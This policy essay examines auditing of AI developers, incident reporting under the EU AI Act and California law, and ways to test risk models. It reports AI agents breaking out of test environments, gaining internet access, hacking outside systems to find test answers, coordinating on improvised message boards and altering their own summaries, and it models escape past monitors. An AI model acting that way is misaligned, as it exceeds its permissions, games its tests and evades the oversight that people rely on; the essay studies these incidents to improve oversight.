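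Experts supported outside audits well before there were many auditors. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists, only about six of whom worked in industry, on 27 measures that developers could take. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. However, the survey asked them to assume that each measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by competent regulators, which leaves out the main difficulties of building a market.

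Business groups are much more pessimistic. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. Their members would pay for the audits, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but their complaint about standards has merit. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for checking internal controls, but none exist for judging whether a risk model is sound.

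### When the assessed company pays

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays can lose the contract by reporting bad news. Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire somebody else the following year. The auditor does better financially with a lenient report when

added chance of losing the client × future profit > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of EUR 100,000 a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. If an honest, critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor is EUR 200,000. If a falsely lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor EUR 2 million in lost business, its expected cost is only EUR 100,000. Rechecking enough of the auditor's work to raise the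 chance of exposure above 10% would make leniency cost more than honesty. Alternatively, a public body could assign and pay the auditor, so that a critical report no longer put the contract at risk.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested both remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the readings at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

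Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a developer's adjusted risk estimates would probably fall too. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut most.

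The treated plants got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Some of the changes would be easier to apply to AI than others.

Capability tests can be checked by having a second team repeat them. If an evaluator reported that an AI model solved 18 of 40 hacking exercises and a second team got it to solve 26, the AI Office could ask the first evaluator to explain the gap. The cause might be an honest difference in effort, but an evaluator that repeatedly reported low scores would eventually attract suspicion. Repeating a risk model's estimates would expose much less leniency. The human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed so widely that a large gap between two teams' estimates would not suggest that either team was lenient. A second team could still check the arithmetic, the sources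 and the list of scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the question of who builds and validates risk models cannot be cleanly separated from technical questions about their design. The Gujarat result supports them, because auditors there had to report a number that somebody else could measure again. A developer that wanted a checkable risk model would have to break it into parts that an outsider could measure, such as the chance that a group of testers using the AI model gets into a practice network.

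Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified firms. A developer could not predict which of ten cyber evaluators it would get, but with only two biological evaluators it would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred, and both might hesitate to offend such a large customer. Random assignment would also require a rule change, because the Code and the Illinois law both let the developer choose its evaluator.

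Central payment would be easier to arrange. Anthropic's June proposal includes government money or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer for money. Illinois already charges large developers their share of the cost of administering its law, and legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge. Ten developers paying EUR 500,000 each would create a fund of EUR 5 million a year, and none of them could punish an auditor by withholding its contribution.

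An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs early access to unreleased AI models, and a developer can refuse access the next time. The Code's duty to give free access after release reduces this dependence a little, but it does not help with tests before release, when the results could still change the launch decision.

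### The tests run with Irregular

An independent evaluator can also do the job badly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had run the tests with Irregular, one of the best-funded evaluators.

An evaluator with Irregular's expertise and experience would probably satisfy most of the conditions in Appendix 3.5, which cover knowledge of the risk, skill in testing, information security and confidentiality. The conditions do not specifically require an evaluator to show that an AI model cannot get out of the test. Samwald and colleagues wrote them in 2025, when it seemed less likely that an AI model would attack the wrong target during an exercise.

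The faulty set-up also makes the results less reliable. A test meant to run on a closed practice network measures something different if the AI model can reach the internet, where it may find real servers, published solutions or other help. A developer that fed such a score into a ransomware risk model could overestimate or underestimate the chance of a successful attack. Readers of the evaluation report would need to know how the evaluator had isolated the test, and few customers can check that themselves.

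The incidents are evidence that the whole field tests dangerous abilities with immature methods, and that a buyer cannot infer quality from an evaluator's reputation or funding. They do not show that outsiders are worse at such testing than developers, since the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month. A misconfiguration can also be the fault of the evaluator, the developer or both, and if the contract does not say who verifies the isolation, probably nobody will.

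Higher standards will make tests more expensive. If a properly isolated cyber evaluation costs twice as much, small evaluators may leave the market, and signatories could more often claim that they found no qualified evaluator. Public test facilities open to any evaluator would avoid some of this expense, since companies would not each have to build their own.

### Does a larger market reduce the need for outside research?

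Fees from developers can probably replace charitable funding for routine tests. When ten developers have to buy external evaluations, evaluators can cover their costs from fees, and a charity that pays for another standard hacking test may only save a developer money. Donations are still useful where independence matters more than the number of tests, for instance in paying for repeat measurements that no developer would commission.

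Risk modelling is different because few customers have to buy it. An evaluator that spent EUR 300,000 on a better way to turn test scores into probabilities would have trouble selling it to developers, who may use any method they can defend. The evaluator would also have to publish the method for the AI Office and other critics to examine it, and competitors could then copy it. The premise that contractors would not do this research anyway is therefore mostly true under the present rules. It is less true of developers, who need risk models for their own decisions.

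Growth in the market could even slow the research for a while. Murray and colleagues already struggled to recruit cybersecurity experts. Audit firms preparing for 2028 will want to hire from the same small group and can probably pay more than universities. Specialists who take jobs checking whether developers followed their frameworks will have less time for research such as estimating the number of ransomware gangs.

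Auditors and evaluators are potential users of better risk-modelling methods, which previously had almost no potential users outside the developers. Suppose researchers wrote a short public standard for reviewing a risk model, with instructions for finding missing scenarios, recalculating the total and finding the break-even values. If the standard cost EUR 300,000 and auditors applied it to ten developers a year for three years, it would cost EUR 10,000 per review. No single audit firm would pay for it, but all of them could use it, and a firm that ignored it might have to justify that decision to the Illinois attorney general.

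The timing of a standard matters because auditors will settle on their procedures for Illinois before the first reports are due, and will probably reuse them for any later federal scheme. If a standard is ready in 2027, auditors could add questions about risk models to those procedures at little extra cost. By 2029, the firms will have trained their staff on compliance checklists, and their customers will be used to passing them.

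## Using compliance reports and incident data to test risk models

An auditor can check a risk model's sources and arithmetic, but testing whether its estimates are accurate requires data on real events. Researchers could test banks' estimates because regulation had produced a daily record of forecasts and losses. AI developers now have to report serious incidents and update their risk assessments, which might produce a record that researchers could use to test AI risk estimates.

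### What developers have to report

Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues also list serious cybersecurity breaches. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the signatory learns that its AI model was involved.

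| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of an AI model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the AI model's role and the signatory's response. The signatory can add a root cause analysis later, including any safeguards that failed. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The chain of events and the root cause are the most useful parts for testing a risk model, because they show which steps happened and which safeguards failed.

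The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to file an incident report about a near miss, so a developer that had ten near misses and no serious incident might never file one. An incident report has to include patterns in monitoring data, such as the number of near misses, only if they may be connected to a serious incident. However, a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report.

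Model Report updates allow another test, which works even if no incidents have occurred. If a developer's risk estimates for the same AI model are unbiased, later revisions should average about zero. If nine out of ten revisions were increases, that would suggest the first estimates were too low, unless people had started using the AI model differently.

China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has since added a duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of incident:

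- Unauthorised access to an AI model's parameters that leads to death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control that causes death or injury.
- An AI model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and was not a catastrophe, so only the last category could cover it. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

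### Who sees the reports

The AI Office must keep incident reports confidential under Article 78 of the Act. It published a blank reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It appears to have published no completed reports or count of reports. California's public records law exempts the incident reports the state receives, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about them every year from January 2027.

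Most of the public evidence has come from developers and independent researchers. OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. In September it announced a voluntary scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within 12, but it has set no deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee can flag a case, but the company decides whether to publish it.

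### What years without a catastrophe can prove

Even a complete record would hardly test an estimate of catastrophic risk. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

A record of ten years without a catastrophe is still consistent with a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Ten developers with such a record would have 100 developer-years, which lowers the upper bound to 3% a year for each developer if all ten are equally dangerous. To support a claim that each developer's risk is at most 1 in 1,000 a year, the ten would need 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take three centuries.

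The same record would do little to settle a dispute between an analyst who thinks the yearly chance is 1% and another who thinks it is 0.1%. The first would have given a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second 99%, so the record favours the second analyst's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

### Testing and updating one step

Individual steps happen much more often than catastrophes. In the ransomware example, the risk model gives gangs without AI a 5% chance of success per attempt. Suppose investigators record 60 such attempts, of which nine succeed, although the risk model predicts three. If the 5% is right and the attempts are independent, the chance of nine or more successes is

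1 − Σ C(60, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(60−*k*) ≈ 0.003

where *k* runs from 0 to 8 and C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 60. That is about 1 in 350, so the estimate is probably too low, or the recorded attempts are not typical.

To update the estimate, an analyst can again treat the experts' judgement as data. If their 5% counts as 5 successes in 100 attempts, adding 9 in 60 gives 14 in 160, or 8.75%, and the expected loss without AI rises from EUR 80 million to EUR 140 million. If it counts as 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimate rises only to 5.6% and the expected loss to EUR 89 million.

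The effect on uplift is harder to predict. If the success rate with AI stays at 7%, the uplift falls from EUR 102 million to EUR 42 million, but this would mean that AI makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If the experts had instead estimated that AI raises the success rate by 40%, the rate with AI would become 12.25% and the uplift would be about EUR 179 million. Better evidence about the baseline can therefore make the uplift more uncertain until somebody also records attempts with AI.

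Smaller errors take far more data to detect. An analyst would need about 1,000 recorded attempts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 7% from an estimate of 5%.

### Back-testing at banks

Back-testing compares earlier forecasts with later events. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank compares its daily value-at-risk estimates with its results over 250 trading days. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the estimate on about 2.5 of those days. To calculate its required capital, the bank multiplies its value-at-risk by a factor that depends on how many times losses exceeded the estimate.

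| Excesses in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

A bank with an accurate risk model still has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while one whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often as it claims has a 44% chance of staying in it. So the test often misses serious errors, even with 250 observations a year and each loss known exactly.

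An AI developer could back-test estimates of frequent events in a similar way. Before a launch, for example, it could estimate how many users will get around a safeguard each month, or in what share of test runs the AI system will try to reach a forbidden network. Accurate estimates would not validate the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, but inaccurate ones would be a reason to distrust the rest of the risk model.

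### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators can learn from accidents that nearly happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended such work. When equipment fails at a plant, analysts enter the failure into the plant's risk model and calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, leading to core damage. An event is classed as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

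In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. No accident followed, so a count of accidents would have left the event out, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that it carried about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the first large study of near misses, tested the Reactor Safety Study's estimate against events from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of about one per 20,000. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the 1982 figures were about 30 times too high. The near-miss data exposed this disagreement and gave engineers specific events to argue about, but did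 not settle the accident rate.

AI incidents might be scored in a similar way. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment, and two safeguards remain between it and serious harm: an automatic monitor with a 20% chance of failing and a human team with a 10% chance. If they fail independently, the incident scores 2%, the chance that both fail. Five such incidents in a year would imply 0.1 expected serious accidents, even though none had happened.

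The score depends on the risk model it is supposed to test. It is too high if the analyst omits a safeguard and too low if a single fault can disable both safeguards. Nuclear engineers have a list of safety systems for each plant, but researchers have no agreed list of the steps that lead to loss of control. Jackson and colleagues note that established methods assume engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, an assumption that poorly fits AI systems in open-ended settings.

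### Aviation's confidential reports

Precursor analysis needs people to report near misses, even though reporting may embarrass them or their employer. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when it was safe to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but only United's pilots heard about it.

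The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before publishing reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

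The AI Office has a channel through which staff can anonymously report problems and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But the channel is meant for suspected violations, and the reports go to the authority that can fine the employer, so it is less suited to an engineer who wants to describe a badly configured test that caused no harm. The independent body proposed by participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop could collect such reports and pass on only the patterns in them. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only a few leading developers and the details of an incident could reveal which one was involved.

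The aviation reports are also voluntary, so NASA warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is. This makes them a poor basis for estimating probabilities, but they are still good for finding scenarios that a risk model has left out.

### What the 2026 incidents can tell a risk modeller

The Hugging Face breach is the most detailed evidence so far of AI agents acting outside their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Agents meant to work separately improvised a message board, gained internet access and broke into outside systems, mainly to find answers to a test. Several numbers in OpenAI's account could be used in a risk model.

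| Quantity | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the developer responds | 54 days from the first recorded unintended internet access to the alert that exposed the breach | One case, and OpenAI has since changed its monitoring |
| Effect of tasks that may be impossible | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board | One set of tests |
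| Dependence between agents | Agents shared what they had found | No measure of how much this raised their success |
| Chance that isolation fails | It failed repeatedly | No published number of comparable runs without a failure |
| Harm after an escape | Stolen credentials and limited private data | Says little about catastrophic harm |

The row on impossible tasks is unusual because it includes a denominator. A task that OpenAI's models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one they had solved (93 of 198, compared with 7 of 700). A risk modeller could therefore treat task difficulty as a cause of rule-breaking, and a developer could reduce the risk by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

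Detection involves two steps, because the employee who sees a warning may not be the one who can stop the tests. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand its significance. A risk model with a single probability for "the developer notices" would have omitted this gap.

The breach is also evidence against treating agents as independent. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of escaping. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one escapes, but almost no chance that 50 do. If the first to escape tells the others how, a mass escape becomes nearly as likely as a single escape.

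No published numerical risk model seems to have included this sequence. The nine cyber scenarios by Murray and colleagues all start with human attackers, and Jackson and colleagues say that established cybersecurity frameworks do not account for AI systems as autonomous attackers. Qualitative work came closer. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered an AI model running inside the company without authorisation. Samwald and colleagues (2025) listed "colluding" with other AI systems and acting without regard to the law among possible sources of systemic risk, but the list does not show how these sources combine or how likely they are.

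In 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 AI models described a precursor event. A hacking exercise failed to start properly, and the model obtained the answer through a fault in the surrounding test system. There was no scheme for scoring the event or determining how many more barriers would have had to fail for harm to result.

### Why the records can mislead

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but did not formally report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, agents targeted the software registry RubyGems. In the other, they took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the wiki to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*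 (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. ABC Color connected that report with the wiki activity, but Euractiv's later account suggests that Regnier meant the report on Hugging Face. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it had not publicly disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had reported before.

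OpenAI may have been entitled not to report either incident. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk AI systems but not the separate duty on general-purpose AI models. For researchers, the legal answer matters less than the fact that official reports covered one of three known incidents at one company.

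Researchers can sometimes estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody reported. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, independent researchers find 10, and four appear on both lists. The independent researchers found a third of the incidents that developers reported (4 of 12). If they also found a third of all incidents, the total is about 30. This estimate will be too low if conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

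Uneven reporting can also distort the test of a single step. Suppose ransomware gangs succeed in 5% of attempts, but investigators hear about 60% of the successes and only 20% of the failures. Successes will then make up about 14% of the records, so finding nine successes in 60 records (15%) would no longer count against the 5% estimate once the analyst allowed for how the records were collected.

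Many reports give no denominator, such as the total number of runs, from which to calculate an incident rate. One of OpenAI's six cases involved 27 instances in which an AI model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The rate would be 0.27% if those came from 10,000 runs, but a thousand times lower if they came from ten million. OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

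Investigators may not know whether criminals used AI, or which model they used. Suppose gangs with AI succeed in 7% of attempts and gangs without it in 5%, but a fifth of the attempts in each group are mislabelled. The recorded rates would be 6.6% and 5.4%, so the apparent effect of AI would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2. Attribution can be uncertain even when a developer investigates its own agents. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

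Old records also become less useful when developers release new AI models. An analyst could give these records less weight, for example by counting 60 attempts with last year's AI model as 30, but nobody has good evidence for how large the discount should be.

New safeguards change the incident rate the analyst is trying to measure. If a developer predicts ten escapes, improves its isolation and then sees two, the prediction may still have been right for the old safeguards. A fair test needs a prediction for the safeguards that were in force. For the same reason, the Hugging Face breach, which involved reduced safeguards, is weak evidence about the versions OpenAI sells.

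### Trials as a partial test

Uplift trials avoid several of these problems because the researchers know who used AI, which model they used and how many people failed. In the ransomware example, experts estimated that AI raises a gang's chance of getting into a network from 25% to 35%. Researchers could test this by having people try to break into a closed practice network, half of them with the AI model, and checking whether that half succeeds about ten percentage points more often.

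A trial would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With 50 in each group, it could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 25% to just over 50%. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore compatible with the experts' estimate.

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written tasks about making a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each condition, the trial could not rule out a moderate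 effect, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best AI models.

A trial can validate only part of the risk model, because volunteers in a practice network can't show how many people will turn to crime. Suppose a perfect trial showed that the success rate with AI is exactly 7%. If there could still be anywhere from 200 to 320 groups, each making two to three attempts a year, the uplift would lie between EUR 32 million and EUR 189 million.

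A trial would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts, who differed mostly on quantities such as the number of attackers. Researchers would need police or insurance records to check those estimates. Asking both groups to predict the trial's result beforehand would still be useful, because they could agree on a probability and both be wrong.

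### What outsiders would need from the AI Office

A yearly total of incident reports would not be enough for any of these tests. Researchers would also need the estimates that developers made before the incidents, and the context to judge which cases are comparable.

| Information | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Developers' dated estimates for each step, as probabilities or defined bands | Back-testing |
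| Number of runs, users or attempts, including those without an incident | Calculating a rate |
| Near misses, with the safeguards that failed and those that held | Precursor scores |
| AI model version and safeguards in force | Separating changes in the AI model from changes in its protection |
| Confidence that AI was involved | Allowing for wrong labels |
| Reporting rules and any changes to them | Distinguishing more incidents from more reporting |

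The AI Office does not routinely receive all of this. The Code does not require a separate report for each near miss, and a developer may describe its estimates too vaguely for any event to contradict them. However, Article 91 of the Act lets the Office require any additional information necessary to show compliance. The Office could start by adding denominators and near misses to the reporting template.

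Publishing the data would require some compromise with confidentiality. With only about ten companies, readers could use a table of incidents by month and type to work out which company had each incident. Combining the data across companies and years would hide their identities, but it would also remove the order of events, which precursor analysis needs. The Office could publish combined counts and let approved researchers study individual records in a secure facility, from which they could take results but no documents. Details of how an AI agent got past its safeguards could remain secret, because most of these tests require only a record of which barrier failed.

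Combined counts should include periods with no serious incidents. Outsiders currently cannot tell such a period from one in which every report stayed confidential.
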